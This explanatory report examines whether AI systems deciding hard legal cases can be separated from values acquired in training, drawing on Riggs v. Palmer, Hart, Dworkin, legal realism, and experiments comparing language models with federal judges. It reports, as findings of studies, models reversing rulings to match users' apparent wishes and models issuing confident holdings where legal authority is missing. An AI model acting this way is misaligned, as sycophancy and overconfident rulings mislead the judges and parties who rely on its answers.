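# Can AI systems that decide hard legal cases be separated from their training values?

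## What does an AI system bring to a contested legal question?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. Products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can read the papers in a lawsuit and draft a ruling. According to Harvard Law School's account of a panel on the subject, a growing number of American lawyers and judges use AI tools in their work, in some cases for the decision itself. Courts in Brazil, which have an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, increasingly use AI to process claims.

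When statutes and precedents settle a question, a lawyer can check an AI system's draft against them. When they leave it open, something else has to influence the answer. For a language model, this may include moral and political leanings acquired in training and, in famous cases, a memory of the result. Researchers have been trying to find out whether anyone can separate these influences from the influence of the law, a long-standing problem with human judges too.

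### A murderer's inheritance

In August 1880 Francis Palmer, a farmer in northern New York, made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was sixteen and afraid that his grandfather would change the will, poisoned him. A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder. He still claimed the farm, and the daughters sued to stop him.

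New York's statute on wills required at least two witnesses, each of whom had to sign at the end of the will. The will then stood, apart from some listed exceptions, until the testator (the person who made it) revoked it in another document with the same formalities, or burnt, tore or otherwise destroyed it. The opinion in *Delafield v. Parish*, another New York will dispute, reproduces the text, and the New York Court of Appeals noted in 1940 that the revocation wording had not changed since 1829. Palmer's will met the formalities, he had never revoked it, and the statute had no clause barring a murderer from inheriting.

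A court-appointed referee and then three judges on the first appeal ruled for Elmer. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court reversed them by five votes to two.

Earl, writing for the majority in *Riggs v. Palmer*, first conceded that the statutes, "if literally construed", gave the property to the murderer. He gave two reasons not to read them literally. The first was their purpose. Legislators wanted property to go to the people a testator had chosen, and they could not have meant to include someone who killed the testator to inherit sooner. Earl said a judge in doubt should imagine asking the lawmaker, as an upright and reasonable man, whether he intended to cover such a case. The second reason came from the common law, the principles judges have developed through their decisions. One of its maxims is that nobody may profit from his own wrong, and Earl held that such maxims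 control the operation of every statute and contract. He also had a recent precedent in the *Armstrong* case of 1886, in which the United States Supreme Court refused a life insurance payout to a man who murdered the person insured.

Judge Gray dissented, and *Riggs v. Palmer*, a history of the case by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, reprints much of his opinion. He argued that the legislature had laid down exactly how people make, alter and revoke wills, so the matter did not lie "within the domain of conscience". In his view, cutting Elmer out would mean writing a new will for a dead man, in favour of people he might not have wanted to benefit. It would also add to Elmer's sentence a penalty that no law provided.

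Both sides could cite law because the same sources supported opposite inferences. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), the ruling that the highest court overturned, Landon had already distinguished *Armstrong* on the ground that an insurance policy is a contract and a will is not, and that no insurer can sensibly have promised to pay its customer's murderer. The codes of France and Lower Canada expressly barred killers from inheriting, but New York had no such provision. Landon took this as an omission that only the legislature could repair. Earl concluded from it that New York's drafters, who knew the foreign codes, had thought the common-law maxims sufficient.

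A dispute of this kind is a hard case, one that competent lawyers resolve differently using the accepted sources and methods. The judges in *Riggs* split, and so did courts elsewhere. *Self-Made Heirship Through Murder*, an article in the *St. Louis Law Review*, describes courts in different states disagreeing on the point, and one state where a court ruled unanimously for one side and then, on rehearing, unanimously for the other. A case can also stop being hard over time. Most state courts that faced the question in the thirty years after *Riggs* rejected the decision, but today it is a standard part of the first-year law course.

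The legal materials of a case are the statutes, precedents, contracts, doctrines and case facts put before the decision-maker. In *Riggs* they included the will, the wills statute, *Armstrong*, the maxim about wrongdoers and the circumstances of the killing. Some legal materials are rules, such as a speed limit or the requirement of two witnesses, which fix the result once the decision-maker knows the facts. Others are standards, such as an instruction to drive reasonably, which call for evaluation. The maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong is much closer to a standard, since somebody has to judge what counts as a wrong and as profiting from it. Hard cases can arise even when the rules are clear. The rules on wills were clear in *Riggs*, but the judges disagreed about whether those rules were the whole of the law on the point.

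### How a language model arrives at a ruling

If a court had given the Palmer papers to a language model, the model's answer would have depended on its two stages of training, the prompt, and chance.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly whenever the prediction is off. The collection includes statutes, judgments and legal commentary, along with novels, newspapers and online arguments about whether the courts are corrupt. The resulting model can continue a legal opinion plausibly, but it has no particular disposition to answer questions. It acquires one in post-training, when the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, which people or other models provide, so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent.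 Post-training shapes both the model's behaviour and its preferences. Moral and political leanings can enter through the text used in pretraining, or through the raters and the developer's guidelines in post-training.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, usually standing instructions from whoever runs the service, the user's question, and any legal materials the user supplies. Training has finished by then. If the prompt includes the wills statute, anyone can read it there, but whatever the model learned about *Riggs* in training is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

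A model writes an answer by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, which is called sampling. Because an early pick affects everything after it, the same prompt can yield different rulings. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's probabilities come to 70% for the daughters and 30% for Elmer. A single run would give one confident opinion without showing that the other ruling was possible. A hundred runs would give roughly seventy opinions for the daughters and thirty for Elmer, so experimenters studying how a model decides have to run the same case many times. An operator can switch off the randomness so that the software always takes the likeliest fragment. This makes the ruling much more repeatable but no better supported.

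An AI system's answers can also vary for reasons other than chance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden put the questions from two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and 2024. The two models largely agreed with each other. Both were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and both reversed themselves in every case when the researchers replied with standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could produce. Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answer to what the user appears to want. Sycophancy is probably part of the explanation, but a good argument should also change a judge's mind, and it takes further tests to tell whether a model is responding to the argument or to the user's apparent wishes.

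Those models are old now, and the paper calls its experiment a simple simulation. A larger experiment, which Harvard Law School describes, had similar results on a narrower question. Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics who is also studying law, asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of words, in more than 800,000 queries. Answers to questions such as whether a tomato is a vegetable changed over a period of months and when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that red is the best colour in the world. Chen also suggested that the stable answers could be useful, because when many models agree across many prompts, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, their agreement may reflect a meaning that nearly everyone shares. But the models may also agree because developers train them on much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement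 among the same number of independent readers.

### What training leaves behind

It helps to divide what a trained model brings to the Palmer papers into four parts.

- Legal knowledge is what a doctrine requires, how courts read statutes, and which precedents bind whom. Nobody wants to remove this, since without it the model could make nothing of the materials in the prompt. It can still mislead. A century of admiring commentary on *Riggs* might lead a model to treat its maxim as settled law in a state whose courts had rejected it.
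- Expectations about what is typical come from the sheer frequency of things in the training text. If murderers mostly lose in court, in reported cases and in fiction alike, a model may rule against Elmer simply because that is how such stories go. No view about justice need enter into it.
- Remembered outcomes are the results of particular cases. Reproducing a known outcome from training data, instead of deriving it from the materials, is memorisation. *Riggs* would be about the worst imaginable test of legal reasoning for this reason: few American law students graduate without meeting it, and commentary on it fills shelves. Changing the names would not help much, because a grandson who poisons his grandfather for a farm is recognisable under any name.
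- Moral and political leanings make up the last part. In the Palmer case they could pull either way. Revulsion at rewarding a killer favours the daughters, and a conviction that courts should leave lawmaking to legislatures favours Elmer.

Of the four, only the leanings are training values as this report uses the term. They are moral or political leanings that a model acquired in training and that affect its rulings even though the legal materials don't state them. But all four can sway a ruling, so an experimenter who sees a model side with the daughters ten times out of ten has not yet learned anything about its values.

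Legal knowledge, values and expectations overlap. Earl wrote that the common-law maxims were "dictated by public policy", so on his account a moral judgement had long since become part of the law, and a model that applies the maxim is using legal knowledge. On Gray's account, the model would be importing a value that the legislature had left out. Which description is right depends on one's theory of what law is. Expectations also overlap with values, because the record of how cases usually end reflects the leanings of the judges who decided them.

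### What the written opinion conceals

A model asked to rule on the Palmer will can write several pages on statutory purpose and the common law. Those pages may not show what decided the case, because each of the four influences could lead to the same opinion. A model that recalled the outcome of *Riggs* and one biased against murderers could both give Earl's reasoning, because that is the reasoning the training text contains on the subject. If the model states its holding first, it writes the reasons afterwards to fit, but even if it writes the reasons first, whatever biases it toward the daughters can already affect which reasons it gives.

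A confident holding doesn't show that the legal materials were sufficient to support one. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how models respond when legal authority is missing, found that most generative language models still picked a holding, some of them in more than four out of five such cases. Something other than the missing authority must have produced those holdings. Coan and Surden argue more generally that fluent, seemingly objective legal prose can hide value choices from the judge who relies on it.

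Human opinions have the same defect, and *Riggs* may be an example. Meyer, in *The Great Murdering-Heir Case* (2024), examined the records of Elmer's trial and punishment and found that his sentence was unusually light. The usual penalty was life in prison, but Elmer went to a reformatory, which released him after about four years. The majority opinion does not mention this. Meyer proposes that the judges found it intolerable that a killer who was already free should also enjoy the farm, and that they picked their principles to suit the result. He adds that the court later discarded those principles and in 1896 used its equity powers instead to keep a murderer from profiting. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody can now do much more to confirm it, because the judges are dead and decided the case only once.

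A researcher with a language model is better placed to find out what affects its rulings. She can change the prison sentence in the case file from four years to life, leave every other word alone, and run the case several hundred times with each version. If the share of rulings for Elmer rises by more than chance would explain, the prison sentence affected the rulings, whether or not any of the opinions mention it.

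### Deciding, predicting and advising

Researchers give models three tasks that are easy to confuse. Deciding a case means saying which side should win under the law. Predicting means saying which side a particular court will favour. Advising means telling one party what to do.

By 1888, Elmer had won two rulings. Someone predicting the final appeal would give those rulings heavy weight, and would also want to know the temperaments of the seven judges and whether the light sentence had angered them. Someone deciding the appeal should give the judges' anger no weight. A lawyer for the daughters would also have had to ask whether the appeal was worth its cost, and even a one-in-four chance of winning a whole farm might have been enough.

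What a model learns in training therefore affects each task differently. Expectations about typical results and memories of similar cases are good evidence for a prediction, but they bias a decision. The judge's politics are also useful evidence when predicting a ruling, though the model's own politics are a source of error. Sycophancy is most obviously a risk in advice, because a client usually hopes to hear a particular answer.

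Some judges would limit models to a smaller part of the first task. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT in 2024 about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute that depended on whether an in-ground trampoline counted. He told the panel at Harvard Law School that he would not want judges to ask a model to decide the case itself. That distinction is sensible but makes little practical difference when a case depends on a single word, because deciding what the word covers largely decides who wins.

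Researchers also mix the tasks when they score models. They may ask a model to decide cases and then compare its answers with what the real courts did, which rewards prediction and memory along with legal reasoning. The answer that Elmer inherits would have been marked correct in 1887 and wrong in 1889, though the facts and the statute were the same.

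## Is there a value-free legal answer to separate out?

Eleven people ruled on the Palmer will, counting the referee, and six of them favoured Elmer. Whether the 1887 ruling for Elmer was a mistake when it was made, or became one only when the higher court reversed it two years later, depends on what law is. If the law already contained an answer, some of the eleven got it wrong, and a language model could get it wrong in the same sense. If it didn't, nobody made a legal error, and there may be no such thing as the model's ruling without its training values. Philosophers of law were arguing over this long before computers could write opinions, and their theories differ on how much there is to separate.

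### Hart's core and fringe

The theory most favorable to separation comes from H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart 1958) defends legal positivism, especially its claim that what the law is and what it ought to be are different questions. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a pair of roller skates may or may not be. General words have a settled core of meaning and a fringe where it is unclear whether they apply. Hart later called this feature of language open texture. A judge can apply the rule to core cases whatever she thinks of it. The rule doesn't settle fringe cases, so she has discretion and must choose with some aim in view.

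Judges can't decide hard cases mechanically. In an example from Pomona College lecture notes on Hart, a judge who sticks rigidly to a definition of "vehicle" lets helicopters land in the park but bans large battery-powered toy cars. The aim that guides a judge's choice need not be moral, though. Hart pointed out that "ought" can express other aims, as when a poisoner whose victim has survived says he ought to have given her a second dose.

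On this theory, a model's training values are only a source of error in core cases. If a model lets a sympathetic driver take his car into the park, anyone can identify the mistake. In fringe cases, removing every value would leave the model with no reason to rule either way.

*Riggs* doesn't fit this picture well, because the wills statute wasn't vague and the will plainly satisfied it. The case seems to lie in the core, and a judge who stopped there would have to agree with Gray. Lon Fuller, a Harvard professor who replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*, thought the idea of a core was mistaken. He restated Hart's thesis as the claim that a word has a standard instance whose meaning stays fairly constant whatever the context. His counterexample was a working military truck that some patriots want to put up in the park as a war memorial.

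Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller would have disagreed little with Hart about cases at the fringe of a rule. He disagreed about cases that seem clear. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Earl had treated the wills statute the same way. If Fuller is right, a model needs a view about a rule's purpose even when the words look clear, and its values can affect which purpose it finds. A defender of Hart can answer that courts sometimes change a clear rule by making an exception to it, and that this doesn't prove the rule was unclear before. On this view, Earl made new law in 1889 while claiming to find it.

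### Dworkin's right answer

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Ronald Dworkin based his attack on Hart partly on *Riggs*. He distinguished rules from principles. A rule is all-or-nothing, so if the law requires two witnesses and a will has one, the will is invalid. A principle has weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. The principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong is a strong reason against Elmer, yet the law does let some wrongdoers profit. For example, a trespasser who crosses a neighbour's land for enough years can gain a right to keep crossing it. Dworkin held that the judges in *Riggs* had a duty to weigh the principle, just as they had a duty to apply the statute. He thought Hart's account, in which judges have discretion where the rules stop, left no place for duties of that kind.

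Dworkin also noticed that "discretion" is ambiguous. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgement, but he can still choose wrongly, unlike a sergeant who may take any five men he likes. According to Dworkin, judges in hard cases are like the first sergeant.

His later work, especially *Law's Empire* (1986), says that a judge should look for the right answer by asking which principles best explain the whole record of statutes and precedents. She rejects interpretations that contradict too much of the record, and if several remain, she chooses the one that makes the record morally most defensible. In 1889 the record could support at least two readings. Courts might enforce every will that met the legislature's formalities, or enforce wills subject to the principle behind *Armstrong*. To choose between these, a judge needs a view about why a community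 should respect the wishes of the dead.

If Dworkin is right, a model without moral judgement would be worse at law. One could still demand that its morality come from the legal record and not from a software company's guidelines for raters. But when two interpretations fit the record about equally well, the judge's own convictions have to decide, which leaves open whose morality the model should apply.

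Other philosophers have objected to Dworkin's view since the 1960s. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both Dworkin's denial that judges have discretion and the distinction between rules and principles behind it. Endicott (2001), in *Are there any rules?*, used *Riggs* to argue that people can disagree deeply about what the law requires even if law is a system of rules. In a reply published after his death, Hart took *Riggs* as a case in which a principle defeated a rule, which would mean that rules aren't all-or-nothing in the way Dworkin claimed. Dworkin had also complained that judges who make new law apply it unfairly to past conduct. A fair response, in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Hart*, is that someone trying to obey the law may be just as unsure what it requires if judges decide by principles.

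Anyone who scores models against an answer key for hard cases assumes something like Dworkin's view, unless the key only records what the courts decided. On Hart's view, the law has no answer in the fringe, so a model's ruling there can be wise or foolish but not legally incorrect.

### Tying the judge to a method

Formalists accept that judges have values and look for a method that will keep those values out of the ruling. Coan and Surden describe a strong version, common among American judges and theorists in the late nineteenth century, in which judges only apply determinate law to facts. Hardly anyone defends that now. In the weaker version, judges sometimes have to choose but should do so as little as possible. Its main form in American constitutional law is originalism, the view that judges should follow the meaning the public would have found in the text when it was adopted. Antonin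 Scalia and Robert Bork, two of its best-known defenders, rested much of their case on the need to constrain judges, who have no democratic authority to impose their own morality.

Gray, dissenting from Earl's opinion, was a formalist in this weaker sense. He wrote that he would have liked to accept views "which commend themselves to the conscience", but he voted the other way. In the court below, Landon had also left the matter to the legislature. An opinion in *Wellner v. Eckstein*, about a widow who had murdered her husband, likewise treats inheritance as exclusively under the legislature's control.

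There is a respectable argument for applying the rules on wills rigidly, but it rests on values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that Hart regarded these rules as giving people a power to arrange their affairs, and counted such rules among law's greatest contributions to social life. That power is much less useful if people can't rely on the result. Reliability is a value, and so is leaving lawmaking to elected legislators. A formalist judge accepts these values in advance, acts on them, and sets the others aside.

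The method also fails to produce an answer in some cases. Originalists concede that the historical evidence may be thin, that the original meaning may have been vague, and that even a clear meaning may be hard to apply to things nobody foresaw. In *Riggs*, an originalist who asks how a reader of 1829 would have understood the wills statute might stop at its words. But Earl quoted Bacon on the old practice of reading past the letter of a statute to its purpose, and a lawyer of 1829 could well have known that practice and assumed that the statute barred murderers from inheriting from their victims. The result depends on which reader the judge imagines, and the method gives her no rule for choosing one. Developers who write an interpretive method into a prompt face the same difficulty. In Coan and Surden's simulation, replacing a short description of originalism with a longer one reversed the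 models' ruling on abortion.

### Preferences in the gap

The legal realists, a movement that began in American law schools in the 1920s, thought formalism misdescribed what judges do. Karl Llewellyn and Jerome Frank argued that social, political and personal factors routinely shape the outcome, since judges have to pick among several plausible readings of words, facts and precedents. Realists considered this unavoidable and, on the whole, useful, because somebody has to settle disagreements in a diverse society. The critical legal scholars of the 1970s and 1980s went further and claimed that most disputes are ambiguous enough for a judge to justify virtually any result.

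Political scientists turned part of this into a testable claim. According to the attitudinal model, which Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth developed for the US Supreme Court, judges vote their political preferences and use doctrine to justify the result. Coan and Surden cite many studies in which judges' votes correlate strongly with their ideology, especially at that court.

The correlation is good evidence about the Supreme Court but much weaker evidence about law in general. The Court mostly picks its own cases, and nearly all of them have plausible arguments on both sides, so the justices' preferences have unusually wide room to affect the outcome. The correlation is also consistent with both Hart's and Dworkin's theories. Hart would expect it in the fringe of cases that legal rules don't settle. Dworkin would expect judges with different moral convictions to reach different views of what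 the law requires, each in good faith.

Meyer's suggestion that the majority in *Riggs* resented Elmer's light sentence is a believable realist explanation. Gray's dissent is harder for a realist to explain, since by his own account he voted against his sympathies. A realist could say he had a stronger preference for leaving such matters to the legislature, but if every possible vote counts as expressing some preference, no vote could count against realism.

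If the realists are right about hard cases, a model with its values removed would have no basis for deciding them. It would probably still issue a ruling, as most of the models in *Commit or Abstain?* did when the authority was missing, but patterns in its training text or chance would determine who won.

### The law of conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden draw a general lesson from the realists, which they call the law of conservation of judgment. Normative judgment (judgment about what ought to be) can be shifted from one person or stage to another, spread out or concentrated, but if it is removed from one part of the process, it reappears elsewhere. They offer this as a rough analogy with physics and acknowledge that nobody can measure the amount of judgment.

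Suppose a judge gives the Palmer papers to a model. She no longer weighs the maxim against the statute herself, but somebody chose the model, and its developer chose the example answers for post-training and the hidden instructions that precede every prompt. The judge still has to phrase the question, decide which documents to upload, and decide which answer to keep if the model gives several. She may not notice some of the choices. Coan and Surden describe a system that stores facts about its users and, after an originalist judge has used it for a while, begins to give her originalist answers she didn't ask for.

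Coan and Surden's simplest example concerns the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In 2024 they asked two models whether it prevents the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's home. GPT-4o said no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude 3 Opus said yes, reading the amendment as a general protection against government intrusion. Gray and Earl had disagreed in much the same way, with Gray relying on the letter of the law and Earl on its purpose. Coan and Surden report only one answer from each model, so part of the difference may be chance. Even so, a user would have received a theory of interpretation she hadn't chosen along with her answer.

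Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren make a similar argument in *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, about a system they built to predict US Supreme Court decisions from the parties' briefs. They report 99% accuracy over two terms, a figure to treat with caution until someone checks it independently. They chose to score briefs on analytic weight, authority, authenticity and emotional tone, and they call this a legislative decision about which briefs ought to win. They seem too quick to treat a choice of predictors as a choice of values. Emotional tone may help to predict how the justices will rule without being a good reason for them to rule that way. The choice becomes a value judgement once somebody uses the predictions to decide cases. Their other observation, that nobody voted for the people who made the choice, then matters a great deal.

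Criminal courts offer a clearer example. Some use tools that estimate the probability that a defendant will be arrested again, and someone has to decide which probabilities count as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, ask whether 20%, 35% or 45% should be enough, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. A lower threshold catches more people who would reoffend but also wrongly flags more people who would not. Data can't settle that trade-off, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class the choice of threshold as normative. An explicit threshold is still an improvement, because a legislature can debate a number more easily than judgements that many judges would otherwise make privately, one defendant at a time.

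This makes the conservation law more plausible as a claim that judgement never falls to zero than as a claim that its amount stays the same. For example, a court could settle every hard case by tossing a coin. The individual rulings would then express no values, and the only value judgement left would be the decision to use a coin. That would be a strange decision, but it would be a single one, and everyone would know who had made it.

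### How much of the law is open?

One reply to the realists is that hard cases are unusual. Hart thought the realists exaggerated, and the notes from Pomona College explain that most laws apply clearly, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow. Published judgments are a misleading sample because few people will pay to litigate a question with a plain answer.

Coan and Surden accept most of this. They place legal questions on a spectrum from age limits and filing deadlines to bitterly contested constitutional issues. Even constitutional questions in the lower federal courts generally have fairly clear answers that judges from any mainstream school would agree on.

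For settled questions, the conservation law is true but unimportant. Somebody still has to choose the model that works out a filing deadline, but if every competent model gives the same date, the choice makes no moral difference to the parties. It is harder to know which questions are settled. Coan and Surden suggest that models might help to sort easy cases from hard ones, but people can disagree about the sorting too, since a judge who looked only at the words of the statute would have considered *Riggs* an easy case.

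Settling one question also tends to raise smaller ones. *Homicide and Succession to Property*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that most jurisdictions came to bar killers from inheriting. It then discusses what should happen if the crime was less than murder and the killer was not motivated by money. It is also unclear who should take the killer's share, and whether he should lose his interest in a house he and the victim owned together.

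A different reply is that AI systems should be compared with human judges, who also have values and don't always disclose them. Coan and Surden agree that the two should be compared, and they expect humans to do better at some tasks and models at others. The evidence so far doesn't help much with hard cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in studies comparing how well algorithms and judges predict crime, and most of the tools now used for this are traditional statistical formulas, not language models. Researchers can often check crime predictions against rearrests, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a hard case was decided correctly.

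Even if the models clearly outperformed human judges, that wouldn't refute the conservation law. A model could be more consistent and less swayed by irrelevant details, and still rule by values nobody had examined. Those advantages might be a good reason to use it, but they wouldn't show that anyone had separated its values from the law.

### Three goals for separation

People who want an AI judge free of its training values may want any of three things, and a system can achieve one but not another.

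The most ambitious goal is a ruling that depends on no values. This is nearly attainable in Hart's core, where a rule clearly applies, since a model can count the witnesses to a will without any opinion about the heirs. In a hard case, a value-free ruling would require something like a coin toss. Dworkin would say that the goal rests on a misunderstanding of law, because interpreting the legal record always involves some view of its purpose.

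A more modest goal is for only the law's own values to affect the ruling, which is probably what most people mean when they ask for a neutral judge. A model deciding *Riggs* could rely on the maxim about wrongdoers, which courts had long applied, but it would have to disregard any indignation about Elmer's four years in the reformatory. This requires a theory of which values belong to the law. For Dworkin, they are the ones that best justify the legal record. Hart would look for values that courts or legislatures had actually adopted, and a thoroughgoing realist would doubt that many of those are definite enough to decide anything. An experimenter can test whether the length of Elmer's sentence changes a model's ruling, but she must first decide, on legal grounds, that it shouldn't.

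The remaining goal allows values from outside the law if someone with authority chooses them and says so. Hart, writing about the dilemmas German courts faced after the Nazi period, said that the thing to do with a moral quandary is "not to hide it". A court might publish an instruction telling its system to follow the letter of the wills statute whenever the result is in doubt. A model that obeyed would not be value-free, and in a state whose precedents pointed the other way, it would also depart from the values in the law. But the losing party could find out which value decided her case and who was responsible for it. A developer that publishes its guidelines for a model's behaviour only partly meets this goal, because anyone can read the values but no public body chose them.

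## Do models follow the law when sympathy pulls the other way?

On most views of *Riggs*, the length of Elmer Palmer's prison sentence should not affect who gets the farm. Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School and Lars Klöhn of Humboldt University in Berlin tested whether such legally irrelevant facts influence real judges, and other researchers later gave the case from their experiment to a language model. Some models have looked much more law-abiding than judges in these comparisons, but it is harder to say whether that makes them better at judging.

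### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave each of 31 US federal judges (their abstract says 32) 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The case was real apart from small changes that the experiment required, but the briefs were fictitious and focused on one easily understood point of law.

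Each judge read one of four versions of the case file. The lower court's decision agreed with a weak precedent in some versions and conflicted with one in others. The file also portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, in ways that had no bearing on the legal question. This 2 × 2 design let the experimenters compare groups of judges who had read different things about the precedent or the defendant.

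The law professors surveyed expected the precedent to affect the judges' decisions more than the defendant's character would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention what kind of man the defendant was.

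With only about sixteen judges for each defendant, a gap of that size comes to roughly seven judges, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. A judge may also lawfully decline to follow a weak precedent. MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017) quotes a summary that includes this qualification, saying that precedent had no detectable effect "when weak". But the weakness of the precedent is probably not the whole explanation. *Judges in the Lab: No Precedent Effects, No Common/Civil Law Differences* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries, including France, India and the United States. The precedents came from a court of equal rank and went against the defendant, for him, or strongly for him. The study found no effect of precedent and no differences between common-law and civil-law judges.

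Law students reacted the opposite way. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same appeal. The students' decisions depended on the precedent and not on sympathy. They also consulted the documents differently and gave different written reasons. Perhaps the students were more faithful to the law. They may also have treated the appeal like an exam, where students are obviously expected to use a precedent in the file.

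### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the model the facts, the legal materials and a summary of earlier decisions, and asked whether it would affirm or reverse. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but the portrayal of the defendant had no effect. The model therefore behaved like the students and unlike the judges, and Posner and Saran call it a formalist.

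Memorisation is a poor explanation of the main result, even though the appeal was real and GPT-4o's training text may well have included the tribunal's judgment or the 2016 experiment. Memorising the outcome would favour the same ruling in all four versions, but GPT-4o's ruling changed with the precedent.

How the model used the precedent is less clear. It might have compared the precedent's facts with those of the new case, as a lawyer would, or just copied the result of whatever earlier case was in the prompt. Both would look the same in this experiment. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a way to distinguish them in a setting where models approve or deny requests. The experimenters show a model the same past cases marked as approvals, marked as denials, or with no outcome marked. They also test past cases from a different request. If the marked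 outcome changes the decision even when the cases come from a different request, the model is copying. A similar war-crimes experiment would need precedents with the same result, some with relevant facts and others with irrelevant ones.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran report that they also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In January 2025 they wrote that such prompts had "little success", and by October they had changed this to "no success".

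The post about the role of AI, which Claude drafted from the paper and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes the model's formalism to its architecture. The experiment can't show that, because the failed prompts are evidence only that those prompts don't work on that model. Post-training could also produce the formalism, for example if the people who rated the model's answers preferred ones that stuck to the rules.

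Posner and Saran don't claim that GPT-4o was the better judge. They point out that it resembled the students, whom most people would consider unqualified for the bench. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The question doesn't settle much, because students lack many kinds of experience, and their indifference to a war criminal's good character may not be one of the reasons to keep them off the bench. Someone who thinks sympathy should sometimes soften the law would say the judges did something right, even if they left it out of their reasons, while a formalist would say they were biased and hid it.

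### A road accident and two states' laws

A second experiment with federal judges used a more ordinary dispute, a lawsuit over a car accident. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 judges 50 minutes to decide the case. The legal question was which state's law applied. Courts have to make this choice when an accident has links to several states, and courts in different states make it differently.

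Klerman and Spamann placed some judges in a Wyoming court and others in a South Dakota court. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the later test on models, explains the difference. Wyoming has a rule, *lex loci delicti*, under which the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived.

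If two people from Nebraska have an accident in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. If the accident happens in Nebraska and the parties live in Kansas, both answers reverse. Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the states and which party was presented more sympathetically in the case file, which gives eight versions.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Their 2021 draft had called the evidence on rules and standards stronger, so they evidently became more cautious before publication. They found no sign that sympathy mattered, which makes the earlier result from the war-crimes appeal harder to interpret. A driver's character may arouse less feeling than a war criminal's, or the first experiment, which had few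 judges, may have exaggerated the effect of sympathy.

Posner and Saran then gave the accident case to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and to several other models of that year. They call the paper *Silicon Formalism*. The Czech trade magazine Computertrends, in *AI jako soudce*, reports these shares of legally correct outcomes:

| Who decided | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
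| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |

According to Computertrends, neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran also found no invented law or logical mistakes in GPT-5's answers.

A fixed habit can produce a score near 50%, just as guessing can. Swapping the states reverses the correct answer, so someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming file and wrong in every South Dakota file, which comes to 50% if the versions were equally common. Someone who always chose the law more generous to the injured person would also be right about half the time. The judges seem to have done some of each. In a summary of their experiment, Spamann and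 Klerman (2023) say that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the old place-of-accident rule. According to the 2021 draft, many judges also awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout may have had one of these habits too, but the overall percentages can't show whether they did.

The spread among the models matters as much as the two perfect scores. People who cite the experiment to show that AI systems follow the law are relying on the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A court that had picked GPT-4.1 in the same year would have got a system no more accurate than the judges, at least on this problem. The spread also suggests that formalism depends partly on competence, because a model unmoved by sympathy can still apply the wrong state's law if it misunderstands the doctrine.

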